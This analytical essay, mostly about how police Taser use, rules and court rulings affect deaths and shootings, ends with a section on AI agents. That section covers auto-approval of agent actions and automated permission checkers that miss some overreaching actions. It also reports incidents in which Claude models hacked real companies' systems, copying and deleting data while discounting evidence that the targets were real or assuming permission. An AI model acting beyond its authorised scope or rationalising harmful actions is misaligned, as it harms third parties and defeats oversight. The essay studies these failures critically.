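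Lee and colleagues speculate that officers used Tasers too freely at first, and that some of the shocks escalated confrontations until officers reached for their guns. Police departments may then have recognised the danger and changed their rules or techniques. UCSF's press release, *First study to test real-world effects of stun gun use raises questions* (2009), describes this as departments having "self-corrected". If so, officers underestimated the harm of a shock at first and learned from experience. In Chicago, patrol officers' use of force also rose, then fell after retraining. But the California survey didn't measure how often officers used Tasers or whether departments changed their training, so this explanation is still a guess.

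### A result based on about twenty deaths

The average department in the survey made about 2,900 arrests in the year it adopted Tasers. If the 50 cities were typical, they had between one and two sudden deaths a year in total before adoption and about seven in the first full year. Over the eleven years there were perhaps 20. The confidence interval accounts for chance but not for mistakes in the reports, and a few misclassified deaths would change the rates a lot.

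The survey also didn't ask whether officers had used a Taser on the people who died. Lee and colleagues think officers probably did so in only some cases. They use each city's earlier record to estimate how many sudden deaths would have happened anyway. They also point out that the cities adopted Tasers in different years, which makes a statewide change in crime or drug use a less plausible cause. But they had no comparison group of cities without Tasers, and 77 of the 84 departments adopted Tasers between 2000 and 2007, so a drug problem that spread across the state in those years could still account for part of the rise.

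The timing of the shootings also fits their explanation poorly. Gunfire deaths had already doubled in the year of adoption, when many departments had Tasers for only a few months and sudden deaths had not yet risen. If overuse of Tasers caused both increases, we would expect them to happen together. Some departments may instead have bought Tasers because of a run of controversial shootings, in which case the rate of shootings would probably have returned to normal with or without Tasers.

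Missing departments could bias the result in the other direction, making the measured increase too small. Several cities with highly publicised Taser deaths declined to provide data, and Lee and colleagues suspect that others with many such deaths didn't reply. They also approached the ten biggest American cities outside California, but Detroit didn't use Tasers and the other nine refused to take part.

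The study is a good reason to watch deaths closely in the first year after police adopt Tasers. It is weak evidence that Tasers caused the deaths, and even weaker evidence of how many they caused.

### Do Tasers replace shootings?

The training exercise with 64 officers from the last section is the most direct test. The researchers randomly assigned officers to carry a Taser or not, then put them through scenarios with different levels of resistance. When the threat was potentially lethal, officers with Tasers were less than half as likely to fire their guns. They also used less pepper spray and fewer baton blows against aggressive suspects. When suspects resisted only passively, the two groups behaved alike, so in this exercise Tasers displaced other weapons with no sign of added use.

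That is about the best result a supporter of Tasers could hope for, but an officer who would try a Taser against a knife in training might not risk it on duty. Ba and Grogger studied police on the job in Chicago and found no clear fall in their use of guns.

*The Influence of Agency Policies on Conducted Energy Device Use* (Ferdik et al., 2014) compared a nationally representative sample of American police departments. Those with less restrictive Taser policies used the weapon more and had fewer fatal shootings. This is what we would expect if some of the extra Taser uses replaced gunshots, even if many others replaced talking. But the researchers say their design can't support causal claims. For example, a police chief in a quiet town may feel comfortable with loose rules, and the town would have few shootings anyway. The researchers still suggest that departments at least consider more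 liberal policies, though a correlation seems to be weak support for that advice.

Court rulings provide better evidence, because police departments don't choose when judges change the law. In 2011, police in Pinehurst, North Carolina, tried to take a mentally ill man, Ronald Armstrong, to hospital. Claims Journal (2016) reports that Armstrong was clinging to a signpost when officers shocked him five times with a Taser, and died minutes later. In January 2016 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this was excessive force. Under the ruling, officers in the court's five states should no longer use Tasers on people who resist custody but pose no safety risk.

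*A comparative interrupted time-series assessing the impact of the Armstrong decision* (Boehme, Kaminski and Leasure, 2022) found that police shootings rose significantly in the Fourth Circuit after the ruling, while weekly shootings fell in comparable states outside it. *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (Monroe, Hatz and Eck, 2024) looked at federal appeals court rulings across the country and compared the change in fatal police shootings where the rules changed with the change elsewhere. Police shot and killed more people when courts became more restrictive about Tasers.

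These two studies are the strongest evidence that taking away a milder option can be deadly, though it isn't obvious why the rulings would have this effect. The Armstrong ruling protects people who pose no immediate danger, and officers would rarely be justified in shooting them, so the additional shootings must have come about indirectly. Departments may have discouraged Tasers more broadly than the court required, or officers may have got into physical struggles that turned into gunfights. Something else that changed in the same states at about the same time may instead have caused the increase, which is hard to rule out because there are only a dozen or so federal appeals courts.

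Neither result measures total deaths. A ruling that leads to more shootings may also prevent deaths like Armstrong's, and one would have to subtract those to know whether the ruling increased deaths overall.

### When a Taser leads to a shooting

Williams, Reinhard and Oriola (2022), in *Fatal officer involved shootings following the use of TASER conducted energy weapons*, report that Tasers were ineffective in as many as 47% of uses. Between 1985 and 2020, American police shot and killed 1,349 people after trying a Taser without success. In 14 incidents since 2004, suspects shot and killed 16 officers after a Taser failed.

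Most of those 1,349 deaths may not have resulted from overuse. If an officer tries a Taser on someone with a knife and then shoots, the officer might otherwise have shot straight away. In that case, the Taser failed to replace the gun but left the suspect no worse off. Counts like this also leave out the cases in which the Taser worked and nobody fired a gun.

Some shocks seem to make things worse. APM Reports (2019), the investigative unit of American Public Media, reviewed cases in which police shot someone after a Taser failed to subdue them. In 106 of those cases, the person became more violent after the shock. Vaughn, Greene and Klinger (2023), in *Revenge Effects and Electronic Control Weapons*, present evidence that having Tasers led officers to shoot people in numerous cases where they otherwise would not have. For example, an officer might walk to within a few metres of an armed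 person to use the Taser, and have no time to retreat when it fails. An officer with only a gun might have stayed behind a car and kept talking.

A mistaken Taser use can end in a shooting, a risk that the simple arithmetic leaves out. With that risk included, the average harm per mistaken use may be well above the harm of the shock itself.

A weaker shock could even increase that harm. APM Reports found that officers in New York, Los Angeles and Houston rated newer Taser models as less effective than older ones. Axon had begun reducing the weapon's power in 2009, and said the change would be safer for suspects. The lower power may not explain the ratings, because Axon also changed other features. If it does, making each shock less dangerous also made officers more likely to have to use a more dangerous kind of force.

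Axon's claim that Tasers have saved more than 245,000 lives in about 4.5 million uses is hard to believe, though Williams and colleagues say no independent database can confirm or contradict it. Spread over 20 years, the figure would mean that Tasers prevented about 12,000 deaths a year. American police shoot and kill somewhat more than 1,000 people a year, so without Tasers they would have been killing more than ten times as many. Even if many of the uses were in other countries, the claim can't be right unless Axon is counting a great many encounters in which nobody would have died.

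### What the counts of deaths can establish

Reuters carried out the largest count of deaths involving Tasers. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, it found 1,005 deaths in the United States between 1983 and 2017 in incidents where police had used one. By early 2018 the count was 1,028, and Euronews' *Over half US Taser deaths were vulnerable individuals says report* (2018) reports that more than half of those who died were in groups that the Taser's manufacturer, Axon, considers at higher risk, such as the elderly, people with heart problems and people on drugs.

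That count covers people who died after a shock, and the shock may have had no part in many of the deaths. Reuters obtained official rulings on the cause of death in 712 cases, according to its account of its methods in Carrier Management (2017). In 153 of them, or 21%, the ruling listed the Taser as a cause or contributing factor, often alongside several others. Axon attributes only 24 deaths to the Taser, all from falls or fires, according to Gizmodo's *New Report Finds Police Have Used Tasers in a Staggering Number*.

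The autopsy figure could be too high or too low. A doctor who lists a Taser as one of five contributing factors doesn't know that the person would have lived without it. But a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm may leave no sign at autopsy, as Tseng (2017) points out in *Cardiac, Physiologic, and Real World Effects of Taser Use*. Tseng, a cardiologist and the senior author of the California study, also cites a review of 50 studies of the weapon's safety. Studies with any link to the manufacturer were 18 times as likely to conclude that it was probably safe.

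*This Is How Reporters Documented 1,000 Deaths After Police Force* (Stevens, Pritchard and Wieffering, 2024) describes how the Associated Press found 1,036 deaths between 2012 and 2021 that followed police use of force not intended to be lethal. Reporters used official records to verify each one. Tasers and holding people face down were the most common types of force, and many people experienced both, so the total can't be divided neatly between them. About 270 of the deaths were missing from all three of the best-known public databases. Medical officials named the police as a cause or contributor in about half the cases, according to *Key Findings From AP's Investigation Into Police Force* (Dunklin, 2024).

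*Why Did More Than 1,000 People Die After Police Subdued Them* (Dunklin, Foley and colleagues, 2024) is more useful than the other sources for separating cases where police used another kind of force in place of a gun from cases where they would not have fired, because the reporters looked at what people were doing when police used force. In Massachusetts, officers found Erich Stelzer, a very large bodybuilder, stabbing a woman, and two officers used Tasers instead of their guns. Stelzer died anyway, but the local prosecutor decided that the officers would have been justified in shooting, so the Tasers had replaced a weapon at least as deadly. In Montana, an officer shocked Stanley Downen, a 77-year-old with Alzheimer's disease who was wandering the grounds of a veterans' home. Downen fell, hit his head on the pavement and later died. It is hard to imagine that the officer would otherwise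 have used a gun.

In about 30% of the 1,036 deaths, someone was in potential or clear danger. In roughly 25%, or around 260 deaths, the person was threatening nobody or had committed at most a minor offence, so a milder response, or none, was probably available. In the other 45% or so, the person was resisting or running away in a situation that wasn't violent. These proportions cover all types of force, and the split might be different for Tasers alone. They also include only people who died, so we can't tell from them how many others survived because an officer chose a Taser over a gun.

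In more recent American figures, most people killed by police were shot. Police Data Archive's *2025 Police Violence Report*, which draws on news reports, obituaries and public records, counts more than 1,200 killings by police in 2025. It attributes most of the deaths that weren't shootings to Tasers, physical force and police vehicles. Everytown Research's *Police Violence* (2026), from a group that campaigns against gun violence, calculates that guns accounted for 90% of killings by on-duty police from 2021 to 2025. At that rate, other methods would have caused about 120 deaths in 2025. Even if Tasers caused all of them, cutting fatal shootings by a tenth would prevent almost as many deaths. But a database built largely on news reports will miss more Taser deaths than shootings, because a death that police describe as a medical emergency may never make the news.

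In the year to March 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, recorded 4 fatal police shootings, 27 deaths in or following custody, and 63 other deaths that it investigated independently (*Annual deaths during or following police contact report*, 2026). One of those 63 people died after an incident in which police discharged a Taser, but the IOPC cautions that the force used did not necessarily contribute to any of the deaths. Police Professional's *Latest figures show fall in deaths in or following police custody* reported no Taser discharges in the same category for the previous year.

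Those figures are not a national count of Taser deaths, because the IOPC has no separate category for them. Its "fatal shootings" include only conventional firearms. If someone dies after officers shock them during an arrest, that would normally count as a death in custody.

### One death in 10,000 uses

Suppose one Taser use in 10,000 kills someone. A police department that uses its Tasers 100 times a year would expect one death in a century, so its officers could reasonably regard the weapon as safe. A country whose police use Tasers 10,000 times a year would expect one death a year, or ten if they used them 100,000 times. If better training halved the risk per use but officers used the weapon three times as often, expected deaths would rise by half.

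Tasers are called "less lethal" because one use of a Taser is less likely to kill than one use of a gun. Whether total deaths rise or fall also depends on how often officers use Tasers and how many shootings that prevents. If one in 10,000 Taser uses and half of all police shootings are fatal, 10,000 Taser uses must prevent more than two shootings to save lives overall. Tasers may well do that. But if officers use them almost entirely on people they would never have shot, even a very small risk per use could cause more deaths than it prevents.

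The risk of death per Taser use is uncertain by a factor of about forty. Dividing the 1,005 deaths Reuters counted by Axon's 4.5 million uses gives about one death in 4,500 uses. Counting only the 153 deaths that an official blamed at least partly on the Taser gives one in 29,000, and Axon's count of 24 deaths gives one in 190,000. All three rates are probably too low, because Axon's count of uses ends three years later than Reuters' count of deaths and may include other countries.

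Even so, these estimates make it hard to blame shocks alone for the rise in sudden deaths in California, which was about 5 per 100,000 arrests in the first full year. If officers used a Taser in one arrest out of every 20, which would be a lot, Tasers would need to have killed about one in every 1,000 people they were used on to explain that rise. If officers used one in only one arrest out of 100, the figure would be one in 200. Chance, or some other change in those cities, probably accounts for much of the increase.

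Small medical studies can't narrow the range much. Tseng discusses one that found 178 cases in which the current had crossed a person's chest, with no sudden deaths. Even if the true risk were as high as one in 60, there would be a 5% chance of no deaths in that many cases. If the risk were one in 10,000, researchers would need about 56 studies of that size to expect one death.

Where police shootings are rare, it is just as hard to detect whether Tasers are replacing guns. If one Taser discharge in 10,000 is fatal, the roughly 2,600 discharges a year in England and Wales would cause about one death every four years. Preventing one police shooting every two years would be enough to offset that. The Home Office's *Police use of firearms statistics, April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) lists between 2 and 13 incidents a year in which police fired at people. There were 39 in the five years to March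 2020 and 24 in the next five, by which time Taser use had roughly doubled. This fall is what one would expect if Tasers were replacing guns, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in 13, and the police also carried out fewer armed operations after 2019.

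## Can rules, training and review hold the threshold?

Rules can reduce Taser use sharply. After a federal appeals court restricted Tasers in 2016, police in several American cities used them less than half as often as the year before. It is much less clear whether total harm fell, because some officers used other kinds of force instead.

### Moving the Taser on the scale

Many American police departments give officers a guide called a use-of-force continuum. It starts with the officer's presence, ends with gunfire, and matches each step to how strongly a person is resisting. The National Institute of Justice uses the term "resistance threshold" for the level of resistance at which officers may use a Taser.

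If a department moves the Taser up this scale, officers need stronger grounds to use it. An officer who could once shock someone for pulling an arm away may have to wait until the person attacks. Each shock is as harmful as before, so these policy changes are a more direct test of the action threshold than the arrival of Tasers, which also gives officers a new option.

Police departments disagree about how serious a use of force a Taser is. *South Carolina 2017 Law Enforcement Census* (Kaminski and Boehme, 2022) asked police and sheriffs' departments in the states covered by the 2016 ruling where their policies would put a Taser fired with probes, on a scale from 1 (talking) to 10 (deadly force). The 61 departments gave answers from 3 to 9, with an average of 6.6. About half ranked the Taser above punches and kicks, a third ranked them equally, and 13% ranked it below. An officer's threshold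 for using a Taser can therefore depend heavily on the officer's department.

### Departments that changed their rules

Miller (2008), in *Examining The Effect Of Organizational Policy Change on Taser Utilizations*, analysed 890 encounters over two years in a department that moved the Taser to a higher level on its use-of-force continuum. Officers used Tasers less often after the change, but the frequency and severity of suspects' injuries and the number of officers hurt stayed the same. Officers believed the new rule had put them in more danger, but most still considered the higher level appropriate for most encounters. (Police Chief Magazine's *Taser Use and the Use-of-Force Continuum* appears to cover the same study.)

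This is encouraging, but the study could easily have missed a modest rise in injuries. Suppose half the encounters came before the change, and an officer was injured in 15% of those. An increase to 19% afterwards would not be statistically significant.

Miller also found that officers met stronger resistance after the change. People may have resisted more because officers waited longer, but there are less worrying explanations. If officers talked to people who barely resisted instead of shocking them, those encounters would disappear from the force records and the average resistance in the rest would rise. Officers may also have described the same behaviour in stronger terms because they now needed stronger resistance to justify a shock.

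A 2005 restriction on Taser use in Dallas may have led to more injuries among officers. Womack, Bishopp and Morris (2016), in *Do changes in TASER use policy affect police officer injury rates?*, used the city's personnel records and found that the monthly rate of officer injuries rose modestly after the restriction, with differences between patrol divisions. According to Kaminski and Boehme's summary, suspects' injuries did not rise. They also cite Bishopp, Klinger and Morris's (2015) study of a Dallas policy change as evidence that stricter Taser rules lead officers to use guns more often, both to threaten people and to shoot. Ferdik and colleagues' national comparison, in which departments with looser rules had fewer fatal shootings, is consistent with this but can't establish cause.

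Training may not prevent such side effects. A large police department in the south-western United States changed its Taser policy in mid-2015 and began teaching officers to calm confrontations. Reported force incidents then increased, according to *Do policy and training changes influence patterns of police use of force?* (Rockwell, Bishopp and Orrick, 2020). The two changes coincided and the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether either one caused the increase. Newly trained officers may also have reported force more carefully.

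### The Armstrong ruling

In *Estate of Armstrong Ex Rel. Armstrong v. Village of Pinehurst* (2016), the Fourth Circuit rejected the idea that resistance alone justifies a Taser shock. Officers had waited only about 30 seconds before using a Taser on Armstrong, who was clinging to a signpost, although three of them and two hospital guards surrounded him. The court noted that he resisted more after the shocks and that the group then pulled him off the post by hand.

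The judges ruled that officers may use a Taser only when there is an immediate safety risk that the weapon is reasonably likely to remove. This made danger the test instead of resistance. Someone who stiffens their arms to avoid handcuffs, for example, is resisting but may endanger nobody. In a footnote, the judges allowed that officers might still use a Taser on some people whose resistance is nonviolent but dangerous.

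Police used Tasers much less after the ruling. Insurance Journal's *How Civil Immunity Lawsuit Led to Limits on Taser Use* (2017), a Reuters investigation, reports that at least eight major cities in the court's five states adopted stricter policies. Taser use fell by 47% in Baltimore between 2015 and 2016. Other reported falls ranged from 52% in Huntington, West Virginia, to 95% in Norfolk, Virginia. Reuters gives no figures for cities outside the five states, so some of the decline might have happened without the ruling.

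A study of one large department in the region supports the link. Officers there used Tasers, and threatened people with them, significantly less after the ruling (Boehme, Martin and Kaminski, 2022, *Evaluating the 4th Circuit's decision to limit officer use of Tasers*). Mark Newbold, a lawyer for the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police, told Reuters that police had at first believed the weapon posed little risk to life, but that "the risk analysis has changed" as deaths increased. In that department, at least, the perceived risk of a shock seems to have risen before or alongside the change in the law.

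### What officers did instead

When the court ruled, Claims Journal reported a prediction that officers would either use physical force more likely to cause injuries or not intervene. Kaminski and Boehme's 2018 survey suggests that many turned to such force. The table shows the changes that departments reported.

| Type of force | More use | No change | Less use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed physical force | 46% | 46% | 7% |
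| Pepper spray | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Batons | 4% | 91% | 5% |
| Impact munitions, such as baton rounds | 6% | 91% | 4% |
| Police dogs | 4% | 94% | 2% |
| Firearms | 7% | 90% | 3% |

Only unarmed force shows a large shift. One North Carolina department said its officers used Tasers and spray less, but took more people to the ground and injured more of them as a result. Across the survey, 14 of 53 departments reported more officer injuries and 6 of 52 reported more suspect injuries.

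Those answers could exaggerate the harm. Only 41% of the departments that received the survey returned it, and departments unhappy with the ruling may have been more likely to reply. Kaminski and Boehme acknowledge that many answers may rest on impressions. The questionnaire also asked whether injuries had increased, with no way to report a decrease, so a department where injuries had halved would have answered "no".

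Suspect injuries fell significantly in the department that Boehme, Martin and Kaminski studied. Officers there pointed guns at people more often, which may explain the fall, since pointing a gun without firing it causes no wound. If the department counted probe punctures as injuries, fewer shocks would also have reduced the total without making anyone much safer. In either case, injuries could have fallen even if the risk of death rose.

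The main reason to worry about that risk is the study by Boehme and colleagues that found more police shootings after the ruling. According to Ranalli's *Policy or Training?*, it covered January 2014 to October 2021 and compared the five states with six nearby ones, including Georgia, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Ranalli is a lawyer and former police chief who works for Lexipol, a company that supplies police departments with policies and training.

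Ranalli accepts that the ruling probably led to more shootings but blames the way departments responded. If an officer could lawfully shoot someone, there must have been an immediate danger, so the ruling would have allowed a Taser too. Some departments nevertheless took Tasers away from their officers, which Ranalli considers an overreaction and a sign of inadequate training. The same court later said that *Armstrong* had not created a Taser rule for every situation.

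That is a good explanation for some of the shootings, so a clearer rule might have prevented them. But an encounter can become more dangerous while an officer waits. Someone holding a knife and threatening only themselves may not meet the test for a Taser, at least as one Virginia department understood it. If that person suddenly walks towards an officer, the officer may have time only to use a gun. A rule that prevents unnecessary shocks could therefore cause a few shootings even if every officer understands it.

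Stricter rules probably reduce added use, but they can also remove some displacement. The available studies don't measure both effects in the same places, so they can't show whether total harm rose or fell.

### What the English watchdog found

England and Wales rely more on each officer's judgement. The law requires force to be reasonable, proportionate and necessary, and officers must be able to justify each use. But the IOPC, the police watchdog, found little in the national Taser guidance about when officers can or should use the weapon.

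IOPC (2021) reviewed 101 of its own investigations from April 2015 to March 2020. In almost a quarter of them, officers may have used a Taser to make someone comply, although national guidance says they should never use it for "procedural compliance". In just under a third, officers may have missed chances to calm the situation. Fourteen cases involved potentially unsafe places or circumstances. Officers fired at 94 people, and more than half of them faced more than one discharge, although some probes missed or failed to work. In eight incidents, a continuous discharge lasted over 20 seconds.

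To limit repeated shocks, the National Institute of Justice recommends that officers reassess the person after each five-second cycle and give no more than three cycles. Unlike a rule about when to draw the weapon, this sets a threshold for each further shock.

Police organisations rejected the review. The City of London Police Federation's *Taser is an essential piece of kit* (2021) quotes the federation's chair, Mike Reed, advising officers to "pay no heed" to the review. The national Federation called it "statistically insignificant", and Lucy D'Orsi, speaking for the police chiefs' council, pointed out that it covered about 0.1% of 94,045 Taser uses.

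They are right that the review can't show how common misuse is, but the reason is how the cases were selected, not how many there were. The IOPC says it investigates only the most serious and sensitive cases. Most of the cases it reviewed involved a discharge, whereas fewer than 12% of Taser uses nationally did. A random sample of 101 uses would have been enough for a rough estimate. If a quarter of them had shown a problem, the true share would probably be between 17% and 33%. The review is still good evidence that a general duty to use reasonable force does not always stop officers from using a Taser for compliance.

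The review also shows a modest success for training. Courses no longer teach officers to use Tasers in direct contact mode, which doesn't disable the muscles, and recorded use of that mode fell significantly, to 41 of about 32,000 Taser uses in the year to March 2020. Several cases in the review still involved it.

The IOPC made 17 recommendations, including clearer guidance on when a Taser is appropriate and more regular checks of body-camera footage. It later asked police forces to share every case in which officers discharged a Taser at a child (IOPC, 2023). Its review would then not be limited to cases that lead to a complaint or a serious injury.

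### Making officers bear more of the cost

A rule about when to use a Taser sets the threshold directly. A department can also raise the threshold indirectly by making each use more burdensome for the officer. Discipline and lawsuits mainly burden officers who were wrong to use the Taser, whereas a reporting duty applies to every use.

Take the earlier example in which a mistake does 3 units of harm but the officer perceives only 0.25, so acts when 20% sure instead of 75%. An expected penalty of 2.75 for each mistake would correct this. If the officer must instead complete a report that costs them r each time, the threshold becomes

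(c + r) / (b + c)

where b is the benefit of a right action and c is the perceived cost of a wrong one. With b = 1 and c = 0.25, the report would have to cost the officer about 0.69 to raise the threshold to 75%. That is more than two-thirds of the benefit of a right action, and officers would pay it for justified uses too. The advantage is that nobody has to decide which uses were mistakes.

Dallas provides some evidence that even a modest reporting duty can help. From January 2013, its officers had to file a report whenever they pointed a gun at someone. Grits for Breakfast (2021), a Texas criminal justice blog, quotes researchers who found that police shootings fell from an average of 15.3 a year in the previous decade to 13.0 in the six years after. On those averages alone, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But Jennings's *Use of force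 policies associated with less police violence* describes research that found a "gradual, permanent reduction" in Dallas shootings, especially of unarmed people. Officers usually point a gun before firing it, so a small reporting burden at that stage may prevent a much more serious error later.

Reporting has not kept Taser use down in England and Wales. Police forces have had to record and publish their use of force since 2017, and recorded Taser use roughly doubled over the next few years as more officers received the weapon. Reporting takes an officer only a few minutes if no supervisor questions the form. Tasers log every activation, so a supervisor can check from the log how many shocks an officer gave, but not whether they were necessary.

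Lawsuits can be a stronger deterrent, but their effect depends on whether officers expect to lose. The officers who shocked Armstrong kept their legal immunity because the law was unclear at the time. The court warned other officers that they might not be protected in future. One North Carolina police department told Kaminski and Boehme that its officers no longer wanted to carry Tasers because they feared discipline. A sheriff's office in the state refused several deputies' requests to stop carrying them.

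Such fear can raise the threshold too far. Suppose an officer already counts all 3 units of harm from each mistake, and a further expected penalty of 6 raises the threshold from 75% to 90%. In the thousand-case example, total harm falls from 94 to 15, but net benefit also falls, from 125 to 80, because the officer passes up many cases where acting would have been right.

Judge Harvie Wilkinson agreed that the officers should keep their immunity but thought the court should not have ruled on the force itself, and he warned of this "over-deterrence". Courts can hold officers liable for using too much force but generally don't hold them liable for failing to act. An officer worried about being sued therefore has a reason to leave a suicidal person alone, even if stepping in would probably save them. If the person then died, the death would not appear in any record of police force.

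## Do people and AI agents act more freely when errors seem harmless?

Programmers automatically approve more of an AI agent's actions as they gain experience, and AI models have broken into real computer systems while describing them as simulated. Both cases fit the idea that people and AI agents act more freely when errors seem less harmful. But neither isolates the effect of a fall in the actual harm an error causes, and other factors could explain much of the behaviour in each.

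### Programmers who stop approving each step

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch this off, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often they do. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share is above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's message until the agent stops.)

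Anthropic thinks experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving its actions in advance. That is probably right for many of them, but an interruption comes after the agent has started work, so it gives less protection against irreversible actions. Some interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm, such as the 17% in which the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The threshold formula allows two explanations for the rise in automatic approval. Users may now see errors as less harmful, which lowers their threshold, or they may have learned that the agent is usually right, so more of its actions clear the same threshold. The agent did get better. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

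The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. A company could separate these explanations by giving snapshots to a random half of its users and comparing how much each half approves automatically.

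Most agent actions can be undone. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by its customers' agents and classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is approximate because Claude classified the actions and privacy constraints kept staff from checking the underlying data by hand. If errors are equally common in both kinds of action, and an irreversible error does 100 times as much harm as a reversible one, irreversible errors account for about 45% of total harm. If an irreversible error does 1,000 times as much harm, the share is 89%. A user who relaxes because more than 99% of actions are reversible could be overlooking most of the harm.

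### Automatic checks in place of approval

People who are asked to approve everything may not check what they approve. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the agent's requests, and people who see many requests stop paying close attention. Most requests may deserve approval, so the 93% doesn't prove carelessness. Programmers who tired of the requests had only two alternatives. They could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that is safe but takes work to set up and blocks tasks that need the network, or they could turn off all permission checks.

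Auto mode is a third option, in which a second AI model allows or blocks the riskier actions. Anthropic chose which actions to check partly by how easily a programmer can undo them. The agent can edit files inside the project without a check, because the programmer can review those edits in version control software. The second model checks shell commands and changes outside the project, unless they match a list of safe actions. This applies the threshold formula sensibly, because the threshold is low only where errors do little harm.

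Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar agent, also lets many commands through because they are on an approved list or run in a sandbox. Its automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and the user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode.

Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

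Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. Its effect on total harm therefore depends on what it replaces, as with the Taser. Suppose careful reviewers catch every dangerous action, people without checks catch none, and each user's agent attempts the same number. If auto mode misses 17% of dangerous actions, it lets fewer through overall as long as more than 17% of its users would otherwise have had no checks. That seems likely, but the calculation leaves out programmers who give the agent riskier work because they know a checker is running.

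### Twice as many changes, with a steady share reversed

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer produced. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

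If the share of changes that get reverted stays the same, doubling the changes doubles the reverts. At 2%, going from 1,000 changes to 2,000 means 40 reverts instead of 20. At this company, the share fell, which offset some of that growth. He and his colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold with AI use, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The 1.4-fold rise is uncertain, because a stricter analysis that accounts for company-wide changes in each month shows no clear rise in reverts when a developer starts using AI. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, so a constant share would have meant about three times as many reverts.

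Reverts are also a poor measure of harm. Each one is a mistake that somebody found and undid, often with only a little work wasted. Unnoticed mistakes may do much more damage, and the study had no data on failures that reached customers or on how hard the code became to maintain. He and colleagues take their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The benefits may have grown as well. Developers produced about twice as many pull requests that added features, so the company could reasonably accept 1.4 times as many reverts.

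The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as the total tripled. People were therefore reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

Workload is a simpler explanation for this than complacency, though it could be complacency. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to check as before. A reviewer who skips a change for lack of time hasn't necessarily decided that errors are harmless. AI tools reduced the effort of writing code, but developers could undo code changes long before they had these tools, so errors didn't obviously become less harmful at this company.

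*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. He et al. found no such gap when they compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, so part of the 8-point difference may come from who uses AI and what they use it for.

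Across the 224 organisations, reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. A relaxed attitude to AI-written code can't easily explain the drop for other changes, unless many of them involved AI that the researchers failed to detect.

### Models told that nothing was real

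An AI agent can also act as if its errors were far less harmful than they are. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, where attacking the wrong target would harm nobody, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In one incident, a model copied a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

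When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, it said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September it regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had discounted strong evidence that the system was real. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% that way. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

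Anthropic then restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with edited evidence. These replays are the closest thing available to an experiment on how harmful an error seems, because they change only how real the system appears. In replays from one point, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It dropped its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

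A decision-maker who followed the threshold formula would have become more cautious as real harm became more likely. Mythos 5 mostly did not, so expecting errors to do little harm can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also identifies recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when it could cause harm. In the formula, this would correspond to a very large benefit from finishing the task, or to little weight on harm to others.

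The other models responded to different information. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. More signs that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%. A third model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, best fits the explanation that models act more freely when errors seem harmless. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and at one point described its own action as harmless and reversible. In replays, it always backed off when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the system was real, and never did when the statement was that the system was simulated.

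When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the scope of its task immediately before its next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule given at the start of a long task may therefore do little to restrain an agent later on.

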